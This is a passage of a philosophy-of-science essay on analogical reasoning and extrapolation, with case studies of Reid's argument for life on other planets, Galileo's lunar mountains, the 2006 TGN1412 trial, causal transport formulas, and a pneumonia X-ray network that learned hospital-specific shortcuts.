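The first row is Mill's rule. If exactly one feature matters and it is equally likely to be any of the 20, the chance that it is among the matching ones is the proportion that match. If more than one feature matters, the chance that all of them match is lower than Mill's proportion. For Jupiter, with five matches out of seven, the chance falls from 71% if one feature matters to 29% if three do.

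Like the probability of a determination rule, these figures are only lower limits on the probability of the conclusion, but they justify preferring the most similar source available. Someone who must choose between the two sources in the table, and knows nothing else, should choose the one that matches on 18.

### What the count takes for granted

The calculation needs a list of features, and there is no natural way to count them, so the result can change without anyone learning anything about planets. For the source that matches on 10 of 20 features, an advocate of the analogy could add 20 more similarities, for example that both planets have a north pole, that both have a south pole, and that both are heavier than a mountain. The source would then match on 30 of 40, and the probability of a full match would rise from 11% to 41%. A critic could add 20 differences to the better source, which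 would then match on 18 of 40, and its probability would drop from 72% to 8%.

We need some idea of which features matter to justify leaving out such silly ones, but the calculation was supposed to work without that knowledge.

Who drew up the list also matters. Russell concluded that similarity's usefulness seems to depend on very basic assumptions about how we represent things. For familiar subjects these assumptions are often reasonable. Farmers have words for the features of soil that affect crops, so a farmer's description of a field will probably include most of what matters for growing wheat, even if she can't say which parts of the description matter.

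Reid's list came from astronomers, who recorded what their instruments could measure, and it includes nothing about air, water or warmth. Suppose again that three features matter, but that only two of them are among the 20. A source that matches on 18 will match on both of those with probability 153/190, or 81%. If the third feature is independent of those two, the probability that all three match is 81% times the chance that the third matches. If that chance is 1 in 10, the result is 8%, which we could not have worked out from the list of 20.

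The Earth is also an odd source because anyone who makes Reid's argument has to live on an inhabited planet. She will find life at home whether it is common in the universe or extremely rare. Life on her own planet is therefore much weaker evidence of life elsewhere than finding life on all of ten randomly chosen planets would be.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption behind the 72% figure is that the two mismatched features are no more likely to be relevant than any others. This is a fair way to represent complete ignorance, but a single cause can change several important features at once. If a planet is much closer to its star than the Earth is to the Sun, it will probably be hotter, and its water may boil away. Reid mentions distance from the Sun only as an exception to the similarity in the planets' orbits.

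Venus shows how badly counting similarities can mislead. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, quotes a 1966 passage in which Hesse says that the argument from human beings on the Earth to human beings elsewhere is stronger for Venus than for the Moon, because Venus is more similar to the Earth. Venus has nearly the same size and mass as the Earth, but its surface is at about 460 °C. If temperature is one of the three relevant features, the probability that Venus matches the Earth on all three is zero, even if it matches on 18 of the 20.

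A change of conditions can therefore alter the features that matter while barely changing the number of similarities. Someone who knows only how many features differ can't tell whether those differences matter.

Sometimes a difference from the known case even makes the conclusion more likely. Biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and in 1993 McKay drew an analogy between those lakes and Mars. Mars today is bitterly cold, like the lakes, but 3.5 billion years ago it was warmer. Cold is bad for life, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the ancient planet was probably the better place for microbes, although it resembles the lakes less closely.

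### Hesse's three conditions

Hesse wanted analogies in science to depend on causes. She set three conditions for an acceptable one:

1. *Material analogy.* The source and target share observable properties.
2. *Causal condition.* In the source, the shared properties and the projected one are causally related, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation may hold in the target.
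3. *No essential difference.* Nobody has shown that the target lacks a property or causal relation that is essential in the source.

Reid's argument meets the first condition. It meets the second in part, since sunlight makes plants grow, though moonlight probably has little to do with the existence of life. It met the third in 1785, but only because nobody knew much about the planets. That condition rules out only essential differences that someone has shown to exist, so an undiscovered one does not count against the argument.

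Each condition also excludes some good analogies. The first would rule out comparing gravity and electrical force on the basis of their shared mathematical law, a comparison that *The Material Theory of Induction* describes as fertile. The second would rule out Franklin's argument about lightning, because he knew of no causal connection between his twelve shared features and the attraction to metal points. The second condition also requires an account of causation, and Hesse lists several competing accounts without settling which is right.

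The third condition has a different problem, because whether a difference is essential depends on what someone wants to infer. Physicists once used the flow of a fluid as a model for the conduction of heat. Hesse counted this analogy as unacceptable because physicists later discovered that heat is not conserved, since it can turn into mechanical work. But an engineer who wants to know how much heat leaks through a wall can still use the analogy, because hardly any of the heat turns into work along the way.

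### Bartha's weaker conclusion

In Bartha's *articulation model*, the arguer must first spell out how the shared features are connected to the projected property in the source. This connection, which Bartha calls the *prior association*, may be a cause, a statistical correlation or a mathematical proof. The features it depends on are critical, and other similarities and differences don't matter.

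Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, gives two tests that the target must then pass:

- *Overlap*: at least one critical feature is known to hold in the target.
- *No critical disanalogy*: no critical feature is known to be absent from the target.

One of his examples comes from geometry. Among all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. If the sides are x and y, a fixed perimeter means that x + y is a constant c, so the area is x(c − x). Calculus shows that this is largest when x = c/2, which makes the sides equal. The analogous claim is that among all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The critical features of the proof for rectangles are the formulas, the fixed quantity and a theorem about maximising a function. Boxes have counterparts to all of these, so the argument passes both tests, and its conclusion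 is in fact true.

If an argument passes, its conclusion is *prima facie plausible*, meaning it is a serious possibility worth investigating. Bartha doesn't claim that the conclusion is probable.

He defends this modest claim with a thought experiment about an earlier time when you knew as little about rectangles as you now know about boxes. You could have foreseen then that you might come to take the claim about rectangles seriously, so you shouldn't have dismissed it. You are now in the same position with boxes, so consistency requires you not to dismiss the claim about them either.

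Reid's argument may also pass, if we allow that he could have spelled out the connection between sunlight and life. Sunlight reaches the other planets, so they share something relevant with the Earth, and in 1785 nobody knew of a critical feature that those planets lacked. This result seems about right, since it was reasonable to wonder about life on Mars, and people were right to go and look for it.

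But the tests are easy to pass. If life on the Earth depends on twenty critical features, an argument for life on Mars passes if we know that Mars has one of them and know nothing about the other nineteen. Mill and Keynes thought ignorance weakened an analogy, but here it makes the argument more likely to pass, because a person who knows less about the target will find fewer critical differences. The tests are acceptable for deciding whether to build a better telescope, but not for deciding whether to rely on the conclusion.

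### Galileo's mountains

Galileo also argued from the Earth to another world, and he reached a much stronger conclusion. In 1610 he watched through his telescope as sunlight advanced across the waxing Moon. Bright points appeared in the dark part, ahead of the advancing edge, then grew until they joined it. He noted that on the Earth the rising sun lights the mountain tops while the plains below are still in shadow. He concluded that the Moon has mountains too.

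He even worked out how tall they are. Some of the points appeared as far from the edge as one twentieth of the Moon's diameter, or a tenth of its radius. A ray that just grazes the Moon at the edge of the light continues in a straight line until it hits the mountain top. Call the Moon's radius R, the length of the ray from the edge to the peak d, and the mountain's height h. The three lengths R, d and R + h form a right-angled triangle, so

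(R + h)² = R² + d²

With R rounded to 1,000 miles and d = 100 miles, h is almost 5 miles. Galileo reported about 4 miles, which, according to *The Material Theory of Induction*, compares well with modern estimates.

Norton uses this case to explain what makes an analogy good. In his view, Galileo's argument depends on the fact that the moving dark patterns on both the Earth and the Moon are shadows, formed by straight rays of sunlight. Given that fact, the existence of mountains on the Moon follows by geometry. The similarity between the Earth and the Moon adds very little to the argument. Galileo could have replaced the Earth with a person's head, which has very little in common with the Moon but is subject to the same laws of light and shadow. When a person turns her head in a room lit by a lantern, the tip of her nose catches the light before the rest of her face.

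Reid also had a law that holds for both source and target, the law of gravitation, but it has no bearing on whether a planet has inhabitants. The laws of light and shadow, by contrast, do determine whether a bright point in the dark part of the Moon is high up. So Reid's condition that the same laws should govern source and target was a good one, but he needed to add that they must be laws about the projected property.

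Galileo's inference still carried a risk, because he had to assume that nothing else could produce such patterns. He suggested that a layer of dense vapour might cover the Moon and affect the light near its edge. If the vapour had bent light strongly enough, his mountain tops could have been something like mirages. Not every comparison between the Moon's surface and the Earth's held, either. The Moon's great depressions look like seas but contain no water.

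### Local facts or general rules

Norton concludes from cases like this that local facts, not general schemas, justify analogies. He calls such a fact the *fact of analogy*. It covers both source and target, and it differs from case to case. He argues that every general schema has counterexamples. Philosophers such as Hesse and Bartha add conditions to exclude them, but the resulting schema always leaves something to intuition. Someone who doubts an analogy should therefore investigate the fact behind it rather than look for a better way to weigh similarities against differences.

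He thinks that scientists already do this. One of his examples is the Reynolds analogy, which engineers use for fluids in pipes. A fluid that flows through a tube loses momentum to the walls by friction, and a hot fluid also loses heat to them. The analogy is that the same process carries both away, and engineers write it as an equation:

f / 8 = St

Here f, the friction factor, measures the loss of momentum, and St, the Stanton number, measures the loss of heat. Friction is much easier to measure, so an engineer who finds that f = 0.02 can infer that St = 0.0025 without measuring the heat loss.

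Engineers assess this analogy by measuring both quantities and comparing them, not by listing what heat and momentum have in common. The equation is a rather poor approximation for gases in turbulent flow, and it fails for liquids and for any fluid in smooth flow. An engineer who had checked it only on hot gas would get the wrong answer for oil in the same tube.

The physicists Blatt and Weisskopf took the same approach to a famous comparison between an atomic nucleus and a drop of liquid. They listed similarities and differences. For example, the volume of each is roughly proportional to the number of particles in it, but the particles in a nucleus obey quantum mechanics and those in a drop move classically. Instead of adding these up, Blatt and Weisskopf calculated what the comparison implies and checked it against experiments. The comparison gave poor results for the energy levels of nuclei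 but a good estimate of when a large nucleus will split, so physicists could rely on it for the second purpose but not the first.

Bartha agrees that no universal schema exists and that Norton's account works well for Galileo and Reynolds, but he objects that it fits only some analogies. In many others, people don't yet have a fact of analogy when they argue. They hope to find one, and they use the analogy to start looking. A mathematician can see that the result about rectangles might extend to boxes long before she has a general theorem that covers both.

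Bartha's other examples come from physics and archaeology. In the nineteenth century, physicists knew that hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies. Some guessed that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The analogy was their only evidence for the guess, but Bartha thinks it was still a respectable reason to look. Archaeologists have likewise used the religious images of the San people of southern Africa to interpret European cave art that is at least 20,000 years old. It is hard to state a general fact about human beings that is both precise enough to support this inference and backed by good evidence.

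Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, replied that Bartha had misunderstood the aim of the theory, which is to explain what justifies an analogical inference rather than how scientists find one. Scientists don't need to know the fact of analogy or be able to state it, just as many physicists rely on the axiom of choice without realising it. But if there is no such fact, the inference is a fallacy. Norton thinks this is the correct verdict on the tuning-fork analogy, because the frequencies have a quantum-mechanical origin and atoms don't vibrate like forks. He also accepts that an account like Bartha's, with both formal and factual elements, could be useful in practice.

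Part of this disagreement is about words. When Bartha calls the tuning-fork analogy good, he means that nineteenth-century physicists were right to investigate it. That is compatible with Norton's claim that the analogy gave no real support to its conclusion.

Norton's standard is the right one for somebody who intends to rely on a projection, but it is hard to apply when the projection is made. By that standard, facts a scientist doesn't know can make her inference justified or unjustified, and the two situations may look the same to her. Galileo was better placed than the physicists with their tuning forks because he had independent evidence about how light and shadow behave. Reid would have needed similar evidence about what living things require and whether the other planets provide it, and nobody in 1785 could have given him either.

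## From laboratory animals to people: the 2006 trial of TGN1412

Like the ancient anatomists Reid criticised, drug developers reason from animals to people, because somebody must judge whether a new drug is safe before the first person takes it. They know far more about monkeys than Reid knew about Jupiter, but this doesn't always prevent mistakes. In 2006 the German company TeGenero compared monkeys with people in the respects it considered relevant and found them alike. Six healthy men then nearly died in the first human trial of its drug TGN1412.

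### Why the company chose monkeys

TGN1412 was an antibody, a protein that attaches to one particular molecule. It attached to CD28, a receptor on the surface of T cells, which are white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. A T cell normally needs two signals to become active, one through its main receptor and one through CD28. TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone, so immunologists called it a *superagonist*. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped that it would multiply regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, and so help people with diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis.

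Attarwala (2010) reviews the animal tests of TGN1412. Rats and mice were poor candidates because the antibody binds only weakly to their CD28. TeGenero chose cynomolgus and rhesus monkeys for its main safety tests. The outer part of the monkeys' CD28 has the same amino acid sequence as ours, and TGN1412 binds to it about as strongly. Monkeys and people also have very similar Fc receptors, the molecules that recognise an antibody's tail.

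The company's similarity rule was therefore roughly that species with the same CD28, to which TGN1412 binds equally well, will react to it in the same way. This rule is much better than the packing house's, and it resembles what Norton asks for, a fact about both source and target that bears on the projected property.

The monkeys received up to 50 mg of TGN1412 per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks, with no apparent harm. The volunteers were to receive 0.1 mg per kilogram, 500 times less. But some treated animals had moderately raised levels of cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other. Dayan and Wraith, whose list of lessons Attarwala reprints, thought this should have prompted more caution.

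### The trial

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men received infusions at a private research unit on the premises of Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six got TGN1412 and two got salt water. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, by the doctors who later treated the six (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), describes what followed.

Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, followed by back pain, vomiting and fever. The staff had started the infusions ten minutes apart, so the eighth man's began about 70 minutes after the first man's. According to Attarwala, the first volunteer was showing symptoms before the last one received the drug.

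The men were having a cytokine storm. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) describes this as a feedback loop in which cytokines draw T cells to a site and make them produce more cytokines. The median level of one cytokine, TNF-α, rose from 2.8 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre within an hour, and to 4,676 within four. Between 12 and 16 hours after infusion, the men became critically ill, with damaged lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal blood clotting. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

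TGN1412 had temporarily raised the monkeys' count of lymphocytes, the group of white cells that includes T cells. But in the men, the median lymphocyte count fell by about 97% within eight hours.

Regulators tested the same batch of the drug and found no contamination and no error in how it was made or given. The government set up an inquiry under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. Science Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reports that the inquiry found no evidence of anything other than an "on target" effect, meaning the drug had acted on the molecule it was designed for. The inquiry also described an "inherent hazard" in drugs specific to one species, because they have weaker effects in other animals.

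### What nobody had compared

Critics first doubted one of the similarities that TeGenero had relied on. Attarwala cites a claim that the relevant part of CD28 differs by up to 4% between monkeys and people. But *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reports that later tests repeatedly found identical sequences, so the problem must have had another cause.

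In *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies*, Waibler, Sender and colleagues (2008) studied what happens inside a T cell after the antibody binds. They found that human T cells produced a late but very long-lasting calcium signal, followed by large amounts of cytokines, while T cells from cynomolgus monkeys produced no such calcium signal.

*Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression* (Eastwood, Findlay and colleagues, 2010) proposed a reason why the monkeys had not reacted as people did. *Effector memory* T cells, which have met an infection before and can react quickly when it returns, carry CD28 in people but not in the monkeys. In the monkeys, TGN1412 therefore had nothing to bind to on the type of cell that probably caused the cytokine storm in people. *Primate testing of TGN1412: right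 target, wrong cell* (Pallardy and Hünig, 2010) gave the same explanation.

| Feature | Monkeys | People | When researchers compared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer part of CD28 | same sequence | same sequence | before the trial |
| Binding of TGN1412 to CD28 | strong | strong | before the trial |
| Fc receptors | similar | similar | before the trial |
| Long-lasting calcium signal after binding | no | yes | 2008 |
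| CD28 on effector memory T cells | no | yes | 2010 |

*Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, a review of animal testing, describes the species difference in the last row as unknown in 2006, so TeGenero had not considered and dismissed it.

The missing CD28 on one type of cell may not be the whole explanation either, because Waibler and colleagues found the calcium signal in human T cells that had never encountered an infection as well as in memory cells. *Living in LALA land*, a later review of antibody design, suggests that researchers also underestimated the role of Fc receptors, which TeGenero had counted among the similarities.

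A different source case would have given a better warning. Other antibodies that act on immune cells had caused similar reactions in some patients, and TeGenero's own brochure for investigators mentioned the possibility of cytokine release. The company could reason from monkeys that had taken the same drug or from people who had taken similar drugs. By its similarity rule, the monkeys were the better source case. The comparison with other drugs would have correctly suggested a danger, though partly for the wrong reason, since Eastwood and colleagues found that those drugs trigger cytokine release mainly from another kind of cell.

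A better-matched rodent test might not have helped either. When Müller, van den Brandt and colleagues gave rats an antibody designed for rat CD28, the rats' T cells became strongly activated, but the rats had no cytokine storm.

### The extrapolator's circle

To check whether monkeys and people share the whole mechanism by which TGN1412 acts, TeGenero would have needed to know how the drug acts in people, and then it would not have needed the monkeys. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about applying causal claims about one population to another.

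Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, traces the problem to the philosophers LaFollette and Shanks, who criticised animal experiments in 1996. They accepted that animal experiments can suggest hypotheses about people, but objected to treating the results as good evidence about people without first showing that no difference between the species affects the result. Anyone who could show that would already know a great deal about people, so it becomes hard to meet Davies and Russell's non-redundancy requirement, that the source must add something to the argument.

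One way to avoid the circle is to assume that a result carries over unless someone has a reason to think otherwise. Steel calls this *simple induction*. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this makes it easiest to extrapolate where people know least, because they will know of few differences between the cases. Bartha's tests have the same weakness.

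The circularity seems less serious than critics suggest. A used-car dealer can learn from other models that matching cars have matching prices. Similarly, a pharmacologist can learn from older drugs how often monkeys and people react alike, without knowing how the new drug works in people. But the new drug must resemble the old ones in whatever made monkeys a good guide, and TGN1412 acted in an unusual way.

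### Comparing only some of the stages

Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. A researcher first works out the mechanism in the animal, stage by stage. She then compares animal and human only at the stages where an important difference is likely. This way, she can learn that the animal is a good model without knowing the whole human mechanism.

His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds that grow on food. It causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People who eat more of it get more liver cancer, but many of them also have hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. An experiment on people would be unethical, so toxicologists needed to know whether people respond to the poison more like rats or mice.

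As Trott recounts, they compared how the three species process the poison:

1. In the first phase of metabolism, all three treat it in much the same way, and mice work faster.
2. In the second phase, mice neutralise it very effectively. Rats and people do not.
3. In rats, the product attaches to DNA in liver cells, and these cells have unusually many mutations of one particular kind. The same mutation appears in human cells that researchers expose to the poison in a dish.

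So the rat was the better model. Trott also reports that rats had much less of this damaged DNA than the human cells did, which suggests that the effect in rats may be a lower limit for the effect in people. He sensibly cautions that the rat measurements came from living animals and the human ones from cells in a dish, so somebody should also have measured rat cells in a dish.

Sometimes a single comparison is enough. Khosrowi describes an abstract version of the chain:

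exposure → X → A → Z → B → E → cancer

Suppose every effect of the exposure on cancer must pass through E. If exposure changes E in people as it does in rats, then any differences at X, A, Z or B have not prevented that change. The researcher does not need to know what those differences are or which variables they involve.

Comparing later steps in the chain improves on listing similarities because it can catch a difference that nobody has thought of. TeGenero compared only the first step, CD28 and its binding. A comparison of a later step, such as the one Waibler and colleagues made with calcium, would have shown that monkey cells were a poor guide, even to someone who didn't know which T cells carry CD28.

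But the method has its own weaknesses. A researcher must know that the poison causes cancer only through E, in people as well as in rats, because the comparison at E would miss any second route in people. She must also know that a change in E leads to cancer in people. Khosrowi notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss questioned whether the aflatoxin research escaped the circle. His doubt is understandable, because if toxicologists know that aflatoxin causes certain mutations in human cells and that these mutations cause cancer in people, they don't need the rats. Perhaps the best reply is that they knew neither step for certain, and that the results in rats made the connection between them more probable.

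Khosrowi's own objection concerns timing. With aflatoxin, people had already eaten the poison and developed cancer, and the question was whether one had caused the other. He calls this *attributive* extrapolation. In *predictive* extrapolation, nobody in the target population has yet had the treatment. In his example, a programme that gives out free bed nets to prevent malaria may work in one region and fail in another, where people use the nets for fishing. If nobody in the second region has had a free net, no statistics from there can show what people will do with one.

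He suggests asking them. Their answers may be unreliable, but they could reveal the fishing problem before anyone runs the programme. Similarly, a biologist can put T cells in a dish with the drug and see how they respond.

TeGenero did use human cells. Attarwala says TGN1412 passed laboratory tests on human white blood cells, which seems to be the kind of evidence Steel recommends. Bartholomaeus, Semmler and colleagues (2014), in *Cell contact-dependent priming and Fc interaction with CD32+ immune cells*, later explained why such tests can mislead. Fresh cells from human blood reacted only moderately to TGN1412, but cells that the researchers had first kept crowded together, as they are in tissue, reacted vigorously and produced cytokines.

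A test on human cells is therefore another argument from one case. The source is a cell in a dish, and the target is the same kind of cell in a body. One relevant variable was how closely the cells were packed.

### The transport formula

The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain in *External Validity* that researchers prefer to list *threats*, the things that might go wrong when they apply a result elsewhere. Researchers rarely state the assumptions that would justify applying it, partly because explicit assumptions invite criticism. Pearl and Bareinboim set out to state such assumptions exactly.

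In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the same treatment in New York, where people are older on average. Write x for the treatment, y for the outcome and z for the age group. The expression do(x) means that the researchers assign x themselves. That matters because older people may seek treatment more often, so people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't. An asterisk marks a probability in the target population. The *transport formula* is:

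P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The formula multiplies the Los Angeles trial's result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population, then adds up the products. Except for the do(x), this is the packing house manager's correction for orchard B, with age groups in place of colours.

Suppose the treatment improves a health score by 10 points in the young and by 2 in the old. (The formula gives probabilities of outcomes, but applying it once with the treatment and once without, and then subtracting the averages, gives the effect.)

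| | Young | Old | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the treatment | 10 points | 2 points | |
| Source population | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 |
| Target population | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 |

A doctor who applied the average of 7.6 to the target population would overestimate the average there. The formula corrects this without a second trial, provided that treated young people fare the same in New York as in Los Angeles, and treated old people do too.

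Pearl and Bareinboim use a *selection diagram* to show where such an assumption enters. Arrows show which variables affect which, and a square marked S has an arrow to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. In the example, S points only to age. The absence of an arrow from S to the outcome represents the assumption that the effects within each age group are the same in both cities. Bareinboim (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, considers how to decide, for any such diagram, whether "commonalities override differences".

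The data alone cannot tell anyone which diagram to draw. In the second example, the researchers didn't record age in either city. They recorded language skill, which has no effect on health but goes with age. To put numbers on it, suppose that in Los Angeles the young all have low skill and the old all have high skill, so that 70% of people have low skill. In New York only 30% do. This could have come about in two ways:

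- New Yorkers are older. Then 30% of them are young, and the average effect is 4.4 points.
- New Yorkers have the same ages but learn faster. Then 70% of them are still young, and the average effect is 7.6 points.

The trial results and the skill records are identical in both stories. A larger sample of the same kind would not help, because the researcher needs to know *why* the two cities differ in skill. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that deciding whether a result can be carried over requires knowledge of causes as well as statistics.

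Another formula applies when the treatment changes z. If z is a patient's cholesterol and the drug lowers it, the researcher can't weight by the cholesterol levels of everyone in the target population. Under certain assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim replace P*(z) with P*(z | x), the levels among people in the target population who take the drug.

### Differences that nobody listed

In a variation of the first example, half the people in the target population, young and old alike, take a common heartburn medicine that completely blocks the treatment. Nobody in the source population takes it, and the researchers have never considered heartburn.

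| | Young | Old | Average effect in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect that the researchers assume | 10 | 2 | 4.4 |
| True effect | 5 | 1 | 2.2 |

The answer is twice what it should be, and the researchers see no sign of the error. They ran the trial properly, recorded everyone's age correctly and made no arithmetic mistakes. The formula would still give 4.4 if the medicine made the treatment poisonous instead of useless.

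Something similar happened with fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B that Attarwala also discusses. Mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and woodchucks had tolerated doses a hundred times the human dose. A pilot study of 43 patients, who took the drug for two or four weeks, at first revealed no liver damage either. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure, and five patients eventually died. Researchers later gave the drug to infected woodchucks for longer, and signs of injury appeared from about the twelfth week. The unlisted variable was mainly the length of treatment, so even a study in people did not predict what would happen to other people who took the drug for longer.

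Khosrowi argues that reweighting also runs into the extrapolator's circle. Two populations may differ in how common a variable is, how strongly it affects the result, or whether it raises the result, lowers it, or has no effect. The formula deals with the first kind of difference. In one of his examples, extra teaching makes schooling more effective in one population because it helps pupils review their lessons. In the other population, classmates look down on pupils who need extra teaching, and those pupils' results get worse. Adjusting for how many pupils get extra teaching in the second population would then make the prediction less accurate. An experiment there would reveal the problem, but it would also measure the effect directly, so evidence from the first population would no longer be needed.

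The same distinction explains why a 500-fold safety margin gave so little protection. Dividing the dose allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than monkeys to the same effect, but it doesn't help much if people have a reaction that monkeys cannot have at any dose, as the 2010 explanation implies. Later experiments on human cells suggested that the volunteers' small dose was close to the one that stimulates the immune system most.

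Suppose TeGenero had known about the effector memory cells and included them in the formula as z. It would then have needed to know how monkeys react when these cells carry CD28, and it had no such monkeys. This is the same problem as with the yellow apples. The company would have learned that it could not use its monkeys to predict the human reaction, which would have been extremely useful, but it still would not have known what that reaction would be.

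### How much a researcher still has to know

Both methods reduce the need to know the relevant variables, but neither removes it. Someone who traces a process can check a few stages instead of listing every variable, and a difference she didn't know about may still show up at a late stage. But she has to know which stages everything passes through, and her test has to resemble the conditions inside a body.

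Pearl and Bareinboim tell the researcher to draw an arrow from S in a selection diagram wherever a difference *might* exist, so she doesn't have to identify the difference. An immunologist in 2006 could have drawn one to cytokine release because nobody had compared that stage in monkeys and people. She could then have seen from the diagram that the monkey results did not settle the question. But a researcher who draws arrows to everything she is unsure of may be unable to carry over any result, so she needs good reasons for leaving some out.

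Duff's inquiry made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). The European research news service CORDIS reported one that requires hardly any knowledge of the mechanism: give the first dose of such a drug to only one person, then wait long enough for any reaction to develop. The first volunteer then becomes the source case for the second, and a far better one than a monkey. At Northwick Park, a two-hour wait would probably have spared five of the six men. It would not have protected the patients who took fialuridine, because they seemed well for weeks.

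## A pneumonia detector moved to other hospitals

A program that reads chest X-rays can do well in its developers' tests for reasons that don't apply at the next hospital. This is a risk even though the hospital's projection seems easier than TeGenero's, which was from monkeys to people. The developers have probably tested the program on thousands of people with the same disease.

When Zech, Badgeley and colleagues wrote *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), they knew of no earlier study that had checked whether such programs work equally well at hospitals that supplied none of the training data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained convolutional neural networks, a standard type of machine-learning model for images, to detect signs of pneumonia.

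| | X-rays | Average age of patients | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 47 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 63 | 34.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 50 | 1.0% |

The networks give each X-ray a score, and Zech and colleagues measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1. All the figures below come from X-rays that the researchers kept out of the training.

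| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did worse at the other's hospital than at their own. Neither did detectably worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network there runs from 0.644 to 0.807.

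The network's AUC was 0.931 on the two hospitals together, though only 0.733 on one and 0.805 on the other, because the combined test includes pairs of patients from different hospitals. About 92% of the pneumonia X-rays in that test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would get 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, of the pairs right. Another 25% or so would be ties between patients from the same hospital, which count half, so its AUC would be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried it.

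The network did about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 does not mean that it got much worse at detecting pneumonia. It would be a mistake to project the 0.931 to Indiana at all, because a doctor there needs to know which of her own patients have pneumonia, and knowing which hospital they are in doesn't help her.

### One X-ray, two hospitals

To use this shortcut, a network must be able to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 96% of the Indiana images. One clue was the metal token in the corner of the image, which technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have been enough, because other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the researchers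 divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspected that this was due to small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

Suppose an X-ray shows a faint shadow on one lung. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that 75% of patients with pneumonia have such a shadow and 25% of other patients do, at every hospital. The shadow then triples the odds of pneumonia, and clear lungs divide them by three. The starting odds depend on how common pneumonia is, which the token reveals:

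| | Token as at Mount Sinai | Token as at NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Faint shadow | 61% | 3.5% |
| Clear lungs | 15% | 0.4% |

These are the correct probabilities for patients at the two source hospitals, so a network that learned them would have made no error there. In Indiana, however, only 1% of the X-rays show pneumonia. A patient there with clear lungs and a token like Mount Sinai's scores 15%, while a patient with a shadow and a token like the one at NIH scores 3.5%. The network ranks the patient with clear lungs as the likelier pneumonia case because it uses the token as evidence of disease.

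A network can identify the hospital, but that doesn't prove that the pneumonia networks did so. To find out, Zech and colleagues assembled new training sets with equal numbers of patients from NIH and Mount Sinai. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only each hospital's share of the cases.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
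|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better a patient's hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did at the source hospitals, which is good evidence that they used the hospital to make their predictions. The losses in Indiana are less certain because, with only 39 cases, the confidence intervals are wide and overlap, but the losses are all in the same direction.

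Such markers exist even within a single hospital. A network could tell X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the system that stored the emergency images had swapped black and white in them. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand, though the hospital's radiologists presumably already knew.

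The hospitals also labeled X-rays differently. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two systems were stricter. The same image could therefore have different correct labels at different hospitals, which is concept shift.

### Grue

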